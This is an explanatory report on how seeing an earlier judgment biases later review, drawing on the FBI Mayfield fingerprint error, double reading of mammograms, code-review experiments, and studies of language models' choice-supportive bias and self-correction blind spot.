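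On April 13, more than three weeks before the arrest, the Spanish police reported that they disagreed with the match. Green and Wieners said they had looked at the print again, but they had not asked what the Spanish objections were. Two days later the laboratory said it was "absolutely confident". The Office of the Inspector General concluded that the FBI should have found out why the Spanish police disagreed and given the prints to a new examiner who had not committed to an answer.

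The examiners were reviewing their own work under nearly ideal conditions for finding an error. They were highly experienced, the evidence was still available, and another police laboratory had told them that something might be wrong. But commitment to their first answer was probably not the only obstacle. The investigators blamed the laboratory's faith in its own infallibility. By then the examiners had also learned that Mayfield was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist, which had no bearing on whether the prints matched. Wieners conceded that they might have been more skeptical about someone with a less suspicious background.

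The examiners' written explanations, dated May 27, were no better. All three now claimed that the print from the bag had been too poor to use. Green partly blamed the quality of the image, although nobody at the FBI had seen a better one. In *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses*, the investigators called the statements insufficient and in some cases misleading, and pointed out that the laboratory later identified Daoud from the same print. They recommended that other examiners investigate such errors in future, because those who had made them were "likely to lack objectivity". Haste may also have contributed, since the examiners wrote their statements within days of the FBI withdrawing the match.

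The same report discusses how to keep verifiers from knowing the first examiner's conclusion. Covering up the signature isn't enough, because verifiers who receive only prints that someone has already matched can infer the conclusion from the request. A team reviewing the laboratory's procedures therefore proposed giving them decoys, including some pairs that didn't match, in one blind verification per case. The Office of the Inspector General objected that verifiers would recognize the blind test and could relax for the rest of the case. It preferred to scatter nonmatching pairs through all verifications and have someone other than the first examiner choose them. One of its consultants warned that convincing decoys might be hard to find, because close nonmatches are rare.

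Another recommendation was that examiners record the features of a crime-scene print before looking closely at a suspect's, and give less weight to any feature they noticed only afterwards. This could expose backward reasoning like that behind Green's five false points, even without a second examiner. A further recommendation was that new examiners start again if a verifier refused to confirm a match. Under the existing rules, a supervisor settled the dispute, so a verifier could be "talked into" agreement or officially judged wrong.

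The drawbacks of blind verification are less clear. A suspicious verifier might reject correct matches, as a code reviewer might reject correct code, and the investigators had no comparison of how often this happens with and without blinding. The nearest evidence is the FBI's reexamination of 16 earlier identifications from digital images, in which different examiners who did not know the original conclusions confirmed all 16. That is too few cases to establish a low rate of false rejections, and there was no comparison group. By 2011 the FBI had nonetheless adopted blind verification in certain cases, including some that rested on a single identification, according to the follow-up report quoted in Forensic Resources' *Review of the FBI's Progress Responding to the Recommendations*.

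### Two radiologists reading the same mammogram

Breast cancer screening provides the numbers that the Mayfield case lacks. In many European countries, two specialists examine every mammogram (a breast X-ray) and decide whether to call the woman back for further tests. The second specialist sometimes sees the first one's decision. Later tests and cancer diagnoses show who was right.

Between July 2009 and July 2011, a Dutch breast screening programme alternated monthly between hiding the first reader's decision from the second reader (44,491 screens) and showing it (42,996 screens). The programme called a woman back if either reader wanted it. The main result, cited in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021), was that the programme caught 83% of cancers when the second reader couldn't see the first decision and 76% when they could. This share,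 which doctors call sensitivity, is the same measure as a reviewer's recall.

Blinding also raised the number of false alarms. For every 1,000 women screened, it would lead to about 0.9 more cancers found at screening and 4.4 more women called back. That is roughly five extra callbacks for each extra cancer, close to the programme's usual ratio, so the extra callbacks were about as likely to find cancer as the others. The study alternated the two arrangements by month instead of assigning women at random, but a woman's health is unlikely to depend on the month of her appointment. A more serious weakness is that radiologists knew which arrangement they were working under, and first readers may have been more or less careful when they knew that a colleague would see their decision.

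In England, blinding was associated with fewer false alarms. Cooper and colleagues analyzed records of 1,119,191 women at 43 screening centers, where the second reader was blind for 34% of the women. When the two readers disagreed, a third reader or a group made the final decision (arbitration). The table shows the results under both systems, and the English results are from after arbitration.

| | Netherlands, blind | Netherlands, not blind | England, blind | England, not blind |
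|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women called back | 3.3% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Called back without having cancer | 2.6% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.4 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Share of women called back who had cancer | 22% | 23% | 22% | 21% |

The difference in cancers found per 1,000 women was not statistically significant in either country. The Dutch advantage in sensitivity was significant, because sensitivity also accounts for cancers that appeared between screenings.

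The rule for handling disagreements probably explains much of the contrast. Under the Dutch rule, the second reader's decision is enough to call back a woman whom the first reader cleared. A second reader who would call her back when judging alone may defer to the first decision if it is visible. Blinding therefore adds callbacks in the Netherlands, some of which find cancer. In England, if the first reader wants to call a woman back and a blind second reader disagrees, arbitration may spare her the tests. A second reader who can see the first decision may go along with it, and at most centers she is then called back without a third opinion.

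The English records contain direct evidence of this second pattern. At a woman's first screening, if the first reader had decided to call her back, the second agreed an estimated 74.7% of the time when the decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. If the first reader had cleared her, the second called her back 2.3% of the time either way. So seeing the first reader's decision seems to have influenced English second readers only when that decision was to call the woman back. The Dutch figures suggest that seeing a decision to clear a woman did have an effect there, since the programme called back every woman about whom either reader was concerned, and a second reader could only add to the first reader's list.

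The English study was observational, and its comparison is less secure than the Dutch one because most centers used one arrangement for nearly all their readings. Other differences between centers could therefore affect the results, and they seem to have done so. First readers called back 5.1% of women where the second reader was blind and 5.4% where the second reader was not, although a first reader has no earlier decision to see. Cooper and colleagues adjusted for differences between centers and readers, and also looked separately at six centers that used both arrangements. In those six, the odds of a callback were still about 12% lower with blinding.

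Arbitration can undo the benefit of a blind second reading. A third radiologist retrospectively settled the disagreements from the Dutch blind readings. Those decisions would have reduced the share of women called back from 3.4% to 2.2%, but they would also have reduced sensitivity from 83% to 76%, the same level as without blinding. The third radiologist was judging old images with no patient waiting, and might have decided differently in practice.

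A second reading can be useful even if it finds only things the first reader could have seen. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screens. The first radiologist called back 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer, and the second added 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. The share who had cancer was therefore 21% among the first reader's callbacks and 13% among the second reader's additions, a drop one would expect because the clearer cases had already been called back. Some of the additional cancers may also matter less. Cooper and colleagues cite earlier English research in which cancers found only by the second reader were smaller and of a lower grade, and treating such cancers does not always benefit the patient.

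The second reader in these studies was always a different person. The studies therefore measure the effect of seeing a colleague's decision, not whether the first radiologist would do worse than a colleague on a second look. Cooper and colleagues mention "alliterative error", a radiology term for a later reading that repeats an earlier mistake, whether the later reader is a colleague or the original radiologist.

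### When reviewers can see earlier comments on the code

Unlike blind readers, reviewers on most software teams usually see each other's comments on a code change as soon as someone writes them. An observational study of tens of thousands of changes in two open-source systems found a link between how far reviewers voted in line with earlier reviewers and how prone the change was to defects, although other factors had stronger links. Such records can't show directly that reviewers influenced each other, because they may have noticed the same thing independently.

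In an experiment on the effect of visible comments, *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers, most of them working programmers, to review one of two short changes to a Java program. Each change contained two bugs of one type and one bug of another. Some developers, chosen at random, saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that correctly pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers counted how many developers found the other similar bug and how many found the different one.

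The researchers expected the comment to help reviewers find bugs of the type it described but make them more likely to miss other types. Examples that come easily to mind tend to dominate people's judgments, a tendency called availability bias, so a reviewer who has just read about one type of bug might look only for that type.

In the first change, the comment was about a missing value passed into a piece of code. Programmers often assume that another part of the program has already checked for missing values. In the second change, the comment was about a corner case, an unusual input that the program handled wrongly. Reviewers normally look for corner cases.

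| Bug that reviewers could still find | Found with comment visible | Found without comment |
|---|---|---|
| Another missing-value bug, first change | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| A different type of bug, first change | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Another corner-case bug, second change | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| A different type of bug, second change | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

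Only the first row shows a statistically significant difference, and it is large. There, the comment reminded reviewers to check something they usually took for granted. Many of the reviewers who had not seen the comment said they don't normally look for missing values, or had concentrated on the logic. When the comment was about a type of bug that reviewers look for anyway, it made no clear difference.

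Spadini and colleagues concluded that visible comments act as helpful reminders and found no reason to change the usual practice. Their evidence that comments don't distract reviewers is weaker than their evidence that comments help. In both changes, people who saw the comment found the different bug somewhat less often. In the first change, their estimated odds of finding it ranged from 91% lower to twice as high as for the others, so the experiment could easily have missed a substantial distraction. After assigning people to a version of the task, the researchers also excluded those who skipped or skimmed the review, which could have made the two groups less comparable.

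The developers were poor judges of how the comment had affected them. Half of those who saw the comment about a corner case and were asked about its effect said it had influenced them extremely, but the group was not clearly better at finding the other corner-case bug. Wieners's admission of bias in the Mayfield case deserves some of the same caution, because people may misjudge whether an earlier opinion has swayed them.

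If comments were hidden, reviewers would report the same bugs several times and colleagues would learn less from each other. Scientific journals accept some of that duplication when they ask reviewers to judge a paper separately before sharing their opinions. For code, whether to hide a comment may depend on what it says. The comment in this experiment correctly identified a specific bug and did not judge the rest of the change. An approval of the whole change would be closer to what the fingerprint verifier knew, and a mistaken comment might lead other reviewers to repeat a false alarm. Spadini and colleagues did not test either case or measure how many false alarms reviewers raised.

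## Experiments in which a model can or cannot see its earlier answer

A researcher can delete a language model's answer from the conversation, repeat the question, and compare the result with what the model does when the answer stays in place. If the model behaves differently, the visible answer must be the reason. A screening programme can't run the same test on a radiologist. It can hide her decision from a colleague, but it can't make her forget it and read the same mammogram afresh.

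Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues made this comparison in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, a July 2025 preprint. Nature Machine Intelligence published a version in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*, according to the references in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026).

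### One question asked twice

The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's openly available models, and 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities. Each question had two options, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. Gemma replied with a single letter and got about three-quarters of such questions right. The researchers measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two letters. They used 40,000 other questions to rescale these probabilities so that they more closely matched how often Gemma was right. They never had to ask Gemma how sure it was, which would have left a statement of confidence in the conversation.

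Gemma then had to give a final answer. In half of the trials, its first answer was still visible in its earlier turn. In the other half, the researchers had replaced the answer with "xx" and told Gemma so. The new prompt also included advice supposedly from another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was neutral (just "xx"). The researchers made up the other model, its answers and its accuracy, and they tested every question with all 36 combinations of visibility, advice and accuracy.

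### Why confidence should stay the same

Suppose Gemma is 80% confident that the latitude is 25.3 and gives that answer. When the question comes up again, the answer in the conversation reflects the same knowledge that produced the 80%. It contains no further information about the city, because the only other influence on it was the element of chance in how models generate text. In terms of probability:

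P(25.3 is right, given the question and Gemma's own answer) = P(25.3 is right, given the question)

Confidence should stay at 80%, because Gemma's own earlier answer is not independent evidence. If a second, independent model also answered 25.3, that would be a reason for more confidence.

This argument holds only if the model can repeat all the work behind its answer, which for the latitude questions was a single step. A coding agent might spend an hour running tests before it concludes that a patch works. If a later session contains only that conclusion, the conclusion is evidence of what the tests showed. The latitude questions exclude such cases, which makes them a clean test for bias, but it also means they can't show how much weight to give an earlier answer after a long job.

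### How the visible answer changed the second one

Gemma changed 32.5% of its answers when they were hidden and 13.1% when they were visible. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after the similar tendency in people. The table breaks the result down by type of advice. Its last two columns show how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below that of an ideal reasoner who started with the same confidence and received the same advice. A score of 0.210 means Gemma's confidence was 21 percentage points too high.

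| Advice | Changed, answer hidden | Changed, answer shown | Confidence error, hidden | Confidence error, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | about 12% | 0% | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agreeing | almost 0% | 0% | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.300 | 0.086 |

The first row shows the bias on its own, because neutral advice adds no information. When its answer was hidden, Gemma changed about one answer in eight, roughly what chance and small differences in wording would produce, and its confidence hardly moved on average. When it could see its answer, it never changed it and became far too confident. The near-zero error in the hidden condition shows that being asked twice did not in itself distort Gemma's confidence.

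### Copying, context and anchoring

Kumaran and colleagues ran further experiments to test simpler explanations, such as Gemma repeating the letter in the conversation without processing the question again. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task chosen so that it would make almost no mistakes, and in some trials replaced its right answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of the wrong answers but only 8.8% of the right ones. If it had just been copying, it would have kept both equally often.

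This rules out copying as the whole explanation. But such an easy question gives a model a strong reason to reject a wrong answer, and it might copy more when it is unsure, as it often was about latitudes. Even on this question, Gemma kept about a quarter of the wrong answers, although the advice given in some of those trials may have contributed.

Another possibility is that models give text in their context more weight than knowledge from training. Gemma's earlier answer was in the context, while what it knew about Ban Pa Sak came from training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the context, so that the facts were there too. Gemma still changed fewer of its answers when it could see them (17.2%) than when it could not (33.2%).

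The bias therefore doesn't depend on context having more influence than training, though that may strengthen it. Kumaran and colleagues report in the main text that the bias was about as large as in the original experiment, but in a figure caption they describe it as significantly smaller.

The last control tested for anchoring, which shouldn't depend on who gave the earlier answer. The researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so the bias disappeared. Anchoring alone can't explain why, because the same letter was visible as before.

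Only Gemma's own answer had an effect, which is the reverse of what the evidence would justify, since only the other model's answer could contain new information. The prompt weakens the comparison slightly because it described the other model's accuracy as unknown and gave no such warning about Gemma's own answer, so part of the difference may reflect doubt about the source. Researchers also disagree about whether stated authorship matters this much when models rate code patches.

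Results from other models support the idea that models treat text in their own turn differently. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed identical answers in either the model's turn or the user's. On average, six open-weight models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer was in their own turn, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. They used all four options of each multiple-choice question, so most of the answers were wrong.

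Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency. Their controls show that the bias depends on whether the model takes the earlier answer to be its own, but they do not show why. Models learn from human conversations, in which people usually stand by what they have just said, so they could produce the same results by imitating that pattern.

### Too much weight on opposing advice

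The same experiment revealed the opposite failure as well. When advice contradicted Gemma's hidden answer, its confidence fell much too far. The correct amount follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If *p* is the initial confidence in an answer and *a* is the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees with it, then:

new confidence = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

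If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall by 17 points to about 63% (0.24/0.38), and the model should keep its answer. On average, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, a drop that large would leave the model about 37% confident, and it would switch answers.

Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should have. Confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports one's view, wouldn't explain this asymmetry. Neither would a general eagerness to please, which should exaggerate the effect of agreement as well as disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential to criticism, but they did not test this.

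Gemma was oversensitive even to worthless advice. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss, so Gemma should have ignored the advice. Instead, it changed its hidden answer more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 92% and 96%. By Bayes' rule, Gemma should have switched only when its confidence was below the adviser's accuracy, so the three thresholds should have been 50%, 60% and 70%.

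These calculations treat the advice as independent evidence, although the prompt described the other model as trained on the same data. If two models tend to make the same mistakes, the correct update is different. But this overlap can hardly justify switching answers on the advice of a model described as no better than chance.

Opposing advice also had too much influence when the answer was visible, about twice the correct amount after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer. The two errors partly offset each other, leaving Gemma 0.086 overconfident instead of 0.300 underconfident. Hiding an earlier answer can therefore reduce a model's bias toward that answer but also make the model more likely to abandon a correct answer when advised against it. This matters for review prompts that hint at a mistake, though such hints are usually vaguer than the advice in this experiment.

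Larger or more capable models showed both failures, as the table illustrates for trials with opposing advice.

| Model | Changed, answer hidden | Changed, answer shown | Confidence change relative to the correct one, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 times |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 times |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measured |

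GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, answered a harder version of the questions. The researchers could not measure o1-preview's confidence because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities. A small DeepSeek model could not follow the advice, and changed its answer more often when the advice agreed with that answer than when the advice disagreed.

Seeing its earlier answer did little to stop GPT-4o from changing it after criticism, but had a large effect when the advice was neutral. The model then changed 35.2% of hidden answers and 0.7% of visible ones. Some of this gap may have arisen because replacing the answer with "xx" lowered GPT-4o's confidence. In the hidden condition, its confidence in its first answer was 0.154 too low, whereas Gemma 3 12B's was almost exactly right.

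### Whether sticking with an answer lowers accuracy

Kumaran and colleagues showed that models are less likely to change an earlier answer, and more confident in it, when they can see it. They did not report how often the second answers were right, but their design makes it unlikely that this bias did much harm to accuracy. With neutral advice, Gemma kept every visible answer, so its accuracy did not change. When the answer was hidden, Gemma was effectively answering the same question again with the same knowledge, and there is no reason to expect such a second attempt to be better on average.

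Gemma was usually right to keep its first answer when given opposing advice. The advice always contradicted Gemma, which was right about 75% of the time, so the advice was wrong about 75% of the time, regardless of the accuracy stated in the prompt. If Gemma had been equally likely to change right and wrong answers, its accuracy would have fallen to about 55% with the answer visible and about 33% with it hidden. The real figures were probably higher, because Gemma was more likely to change answers it was unsure of. But if the adviser had really been right 90% of the time, keeping the first answer as often would have left many errors uncorrected.

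Excess confidence can do harm even when accuracy stays the same. If a system sends only low-confidence answers to a person for checking, more errors will get through when the model's confidence rises on every answer.

Evidence on accuracy from other kinds of task is mixed. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about videos, in conversations that spread each question over several turns. Deleting a model's earlier replies before it gave its final answer raised accuracy in all six, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. Wrong earlier replies also biased later answers. But a model that replies before it has the whole question is more likely to be wrong than one reviewing finished work, so there was more to gain from deletion.

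In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026), models answered from a set of evidence, then had to reconsider after part of the support for their answer was withdrawn. On one dataset, when the right answer stayed the same, hiding the models' earlier answer from them raised accuracy by only 0.9 points, while hiding the evidence lowered it by 12.3 points.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took ordinary conversations and either replaced each of the model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary or kept only the latest exchange. The next reply was often about as good, with roughly one-eighth as much context. They also found that errors in full replies could carry over into later ones. But a summary can preserve a wrong conclusion too, so shortening the history doesn't necessarily remove its influence.

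### An answer's effect on a different question

After judging one part of a patch correct, a model will usually go on to judge related parts. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) tested whether a model's yes or no to one question affects its answer to another.

Armstrong wrote six yes/no questions about each of 120 subjects, including whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding, and asked them in 3,600 ordered pairs. For each pair, Armstrong planted "Yes" as the model's first answer in one conversation and "No" in another, then compared the probability of a "Yes" to the second question. The two conversations were otherwise identical, so the planted word must have caused any difference. The average shift was between 6 and 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 open-weight models, and 71 points in the other, the smallest Qwen3 model.

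In 15 of the models, a planted "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely for more than half of the pairs. This is sometimes reasonable, since someone who calls chess a sport might be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. But the meaning of the questions can't explain why the effect changed with the prompt in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. A planted "Yes" made another "Yes" more likely in 12% of pairs when the prompt asked this model to answer as a survey respondent, and in 81% when the prompt described it as a helpful assistant. A developer therefore can't correct for the effect by assuming that an earlier "Yes" will make a later one more likely.

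Armstrong also examined the models' internal activity, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. This activity differed depending on whether the model had answered "Yes" or "No", and a component of the difference was similar across topics. Removing this shared component left at most 17% of the effect in any model, while removing a random component usually left nearly all of it. In two Qwen3 models, removing the shared component also reversed more than a third of the answers to questions asked in isolation. The component seems to be partly a general inclination towards yes or no, and Armstrong does not recommend removing it in practice without further tests.

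Armstrong did not include a comparison in which the first answer was attributed to someone else, as Kumaran and colleagues did, so plain anchoring could explain the result. The planted answers were also off-policy, and many of the questions were matters of opinion. The experiment shows that one judgment can alter the next, but not whether it makes the next one less accurate.

### Positions presented as the model's own past judgment

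Newer models may be less influenced by positions presented as their own earlier answers. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas to answer on a seven-point scale. They recorded each model's preferred answer, then repeated the dilemma with an added line that presented a different position as the model's own previous answer, the user's or another AI's. They counted the model as adopting that position if it then gave it a higher probability than its original preference.

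| Model | Adopted as its own | Adopted as the user's | Adopted as another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |

Wang and Koch class these three models as older. In a related test, the five newer models adopted positions presented as their own in only 12% to 42% of cases. All five still adopted these more often than positions attributed to another AI, but the gap was smaller, ranging from 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 27 for Qwen-3.7-Max.

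The models' age may not explain the difference. Wang and Koch acknowledge that their newer models are also more capable. They also group models inconsistently, counting Phi-4 as newer in this part of the study but as older in another. Adopting a planted position on a moral dilemma is also less clearly a mistake than adopting a wrong latitude, because moral dilemmas have no agreed right answer.

In a smaller test with four models and 20 dilemmas, much of the effect came from the word "your". Qwen-3.7-Max adopted the position in 35.8% of cases when the line called it "your" answer without the words "Note that", and in 10.0% when neither was present. GPT-4o responded strongly only to the two together, adopting the position in 80.6% of cases with "Note that your", compared with 24.2% with "your" alone and 13.3% with "Note that" alone. The wording made little difference for GPT-5.4 and its smaller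 version.

Wang and Koch then challenged the adopted positions with an argument for the model's original preference. Seven of the eight models still favored the planted position in 26% to 47% of these cases, and Qwen-2.5 did so in 86%. The newer models, which had adopted fewer positions, were no more likely to give them up. Wang and Koch interpret these results as lasting commitment, but each challenge was a separate request that repeated the line about the planted position. The models could not see the earlier round, so the figures show only how often that line outweighed an argument against it.

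## Experiments that present the same error as the model's own or as the user's

Ken Tsui's Self-Correction Bench, released in 2025 and since revised, compares how often language models correct an error in their own turn with how often they correct the same error in the user's turn.

The simplest items pair a question such as "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" with the reply "The answer is 3." The two versions of each item differ only in whether the wrong answer appears in the assistant turn, as if the model had just written it, or in the user turn. The model continues from there, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether it reaches the right answer. Correcting the error takes the same knowledge in both versions, so a model that corrects only the user's error has that knowledge but doesn't apply it to the error presented as its own.

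The benchmark has three datasets. SCLI5 contains trivial questions about adding or subtracting one, neighboring letters of the alphabet, and which of two numbers is larger. GSM8K-SC contains grade-school word problems. Tsui had a model rewrite a correct solution to each problem so that it contained one mistake, such as a misreading of the problem, a bad plan or an arithmetic slip, that led to a wrong answer. PRM800K-SC contains harder mathematics, and Tsui rates its errors as the most realistic. The table shows the average rate at which 14 open-weight models without built-in reasoning corrected the errors. The last column shows results when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

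| Dataset | Items | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

### Calculating the blind spot

The self-correction blind spot is the share of a model's ability to correct an error that is lost when the error is in its own turn:

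blind spot = 1 − (accuracy on errors in the model's turn / accuracy on errors in the user's turn)

If a model corrects 0.556 of the errors in the user's turn and 0.363 of those in its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.363/0.556, or 0.347. A blind spot of zero means that the model corrects the same share of errors in both turns, and a negative one that it corrects a larger share in its own.

The 14 models had an average blind spot of 64.5%, but they differed widely. On SCLI5, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B corrected 0.4%.

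Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be large even when the gap in accuracy is fairly small. On PRM800K-SC, Claude 3.5 Haiku corrected 38.2% of the user's errors and 8.0% of those in its own turn, a gap of 30 percentage points and a blind spot of 79%. On SCLI5, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the user's errors and 42.7% of those in its own turn, a larger gap of 57 points but a smaller blind spot of 57%.

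Eagerness to please should make models accept a user's wrong answer, so it can't explain these results. A simpler explanation is that the two versions leave the model at different points in the conversation. After a user's message, the model has to write a new reply and can solve the problem from the start. When "The answer is 3." is already in the model's own turn, the reply looks finished, and the model may be most likely to stop there. Tsui therefore limits the claim to conversational role, meaning whose turn the text is in, and doesn't claim to have isolated the effect of authorship.

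The gap also appears outside mathematics. In a task that involves tracking objects as people swap them, Qwen3-14B corrected 99.6% of the errors in the user's turn and 9.6% of those in its own. *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 968 conversations involving software tools. The models reliably identified the user's errors but struggled with the assistant's. This comparison is less direct than Tsui's, because users and assistants make different kinds of mistakes when using tools.

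### Correcting an error without mentioning it

A model can also get the right answer without pointing out that an earlier step was wrong. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, counted a correction only if the model named the wrong claim and rejected it. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in an agent's written reasoning and, for each experiment, kept 30 tasks in which the agent had failed to correct it. They then asked the agent to check its reasoning and name any wrong result. In some conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word in a user message, a calculator's output or a block labeled as the system's memory.

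Repeating an incorrect claim outside the model's reasoning raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. On logic puzzles, for example, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it 93.3% of the time when a user message repeated it.

When the researchers repeated the claim inside the agent's own reasoning, explicit corrections rose by only 6.7 points, which was not statistically significant, so the effect probably did not come just from a repeated claim being easier to find. In Qwen2.5-72B, the rate of explicit corrections was 16.7% without a second copy, 40.0% when the copy stood between neutral tags, and 70.0% when it was in the memory block. So a little under half of the gain came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text, and the rest from presenting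 it as the system's memory.

General warnings were less useful. Telling Qwen2.5-72B that its previous thoughts might contain errors reduced explicit corrections from 16.7% to 3.3%. The model usually re-derived the right answer without identifying the wrong step.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can check the claim but have not learned to treat their own reasoning as something they can reject. The final answers changed little in any condition, so their result is mainly about reporting errors, whereas Tsui found large differences in whether models reached the right answer. The request to check may explain this difference, because it prompted the agent to redo the calculation even when the claim was in its own reasoning. In Tsui's benchmark, the model continues without being asked to check.

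*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports what happened after an error was planted partway through a model's reasoning. The model corrected the error in 27% of continuations, reached the right answer without mentioning it in 45%, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28%. The success rate is therefore 27% if only explicit corrections count and 72% if all right answers count. The second rate matters more to someone who needs only the answer, but the silent corrections are misses for a reviewer who is supposed to list the faults in a document.

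### Training data as the cause

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples used to train models after their initial training on large amounts of text. People who write or rate model answers prefer polished ones, so these examples rarely contain an error followed by its correction. A model trained on them learns to respond to other people's mistakes but gets little practice at stopping to correct its own.

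To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces in which a model makes mistakes and corrects them. The average blind spot fell by 76.0%.

| Dataset | User's turn, before → after | Model's turn, before → after | Blind spot, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7% → 67.8% | 13.6% → 61.9% | 82.9% → 8.8% |
| GSM8K-SC | 65.2% → 55.6% | 1.9% → 36.3% | 97.1% → 34.7% |
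| PRM800K-SC | 18.1% → 29.5% | 2.0% → 23.2% | 88.9% → 21.2% |

Over 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than facts that helped with these problems. The reduction in the blind spot slightly overstates the improvement in self-correction, because the model also became worse at correcting the user's errors on the first two datasets. That decline alone would shrink the blind spot. If the model's accuracy on the user's errors in GSM8K-SC had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot there would have been 44% instead of 35%.

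Training on any new material might change how a model treats its own turn, and the traces contained more than corrections. A comparison run suggested that the error-correction content accounted for much of the effect. The run did not fully isolate that content, because the remaining solutions still ruled out wrong multiple-choice options one by one, which resembles correcting an error.

DeepSeek trained two Llama models on about 600,000 reasoning traces, and their blind spots were 84.1% smaller on average than those of the models they were based on. But the smaller of the two still had a blind spot of 49% on SCLI5, the easiest dataset, where it corrected 90.6% of the user's errors and 46.2% of those in its own turn.

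### Adding "Wait" and changing internal activity

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%, without any training. "But" and "However" helped less. On GSM8K-SC, "Wait" raised accuracy on errors in the model's turn from 18.3% to 79.6%, while the other two words raised it to about 60%. It is hard to end a reply right after any of these words, and in ordinary writing they often come before a change of mind.

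Tsui also looked for a sign of conversational role in the models' internal activity. Moving the same error from the model's turn to the user's turn changed this activity in a similar way across all three datasets. Tsui calls this shared change the conversational-role direction. It is like a line through the space of possible internal states, with text in the model's turn towards one end and text in the user's turn towards the other.

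Researchers can push a model's activity along such a line as it processes text, which is called steering. Tsui pushed the activity of Llama-3.1-8B towards the user's end while the error remained in the model's own turn. On GSM8K-SC, the model corrected 25.8% of the errors, up from 1.9%. Pushing equally hard in a random direction left the rate at 1.9%, and pushing the opposite way reduced it to zero. When Tsui pushed even harder towards the user's end, the model sometimes began a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as if replying to someone else's message.

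Even the strongest steering raised the rate only to 31.4%, less than half of the 65.2% that Llama achieved when the error really was in the user's turn. Qwen2.5-7B also improved on the two mathematics datasets. On SCLI5 its blind spot was only 18%, too small to distinguish the effect of steering from that of the controls.

"Wait" could work by moving the model's activity along the same line as steering does, so Tsui measured how far the word moved it, in steering units. In Llama, steering by 1 unit had raised corrections on GSM8K-SC only from 1.9% to 3.4%, and it took 3 units to reach 25.8%. "Wait" moved the activity by an average of 0.09 units in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen, far too little to explain its effect. Tsui concludes that "Wait" works mainly through a separate mechanism, probably an association learned in initial training between such words and rechecking what came before.

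This evidence comes from one layer (a stage of processing) in each of two fairly small models. "Wait" might still affect how the models represent conversational role at another layer or later in the reply. But the measurement counts against the simplest explanation, that "Wait" makes the model treat its own text as the user's.

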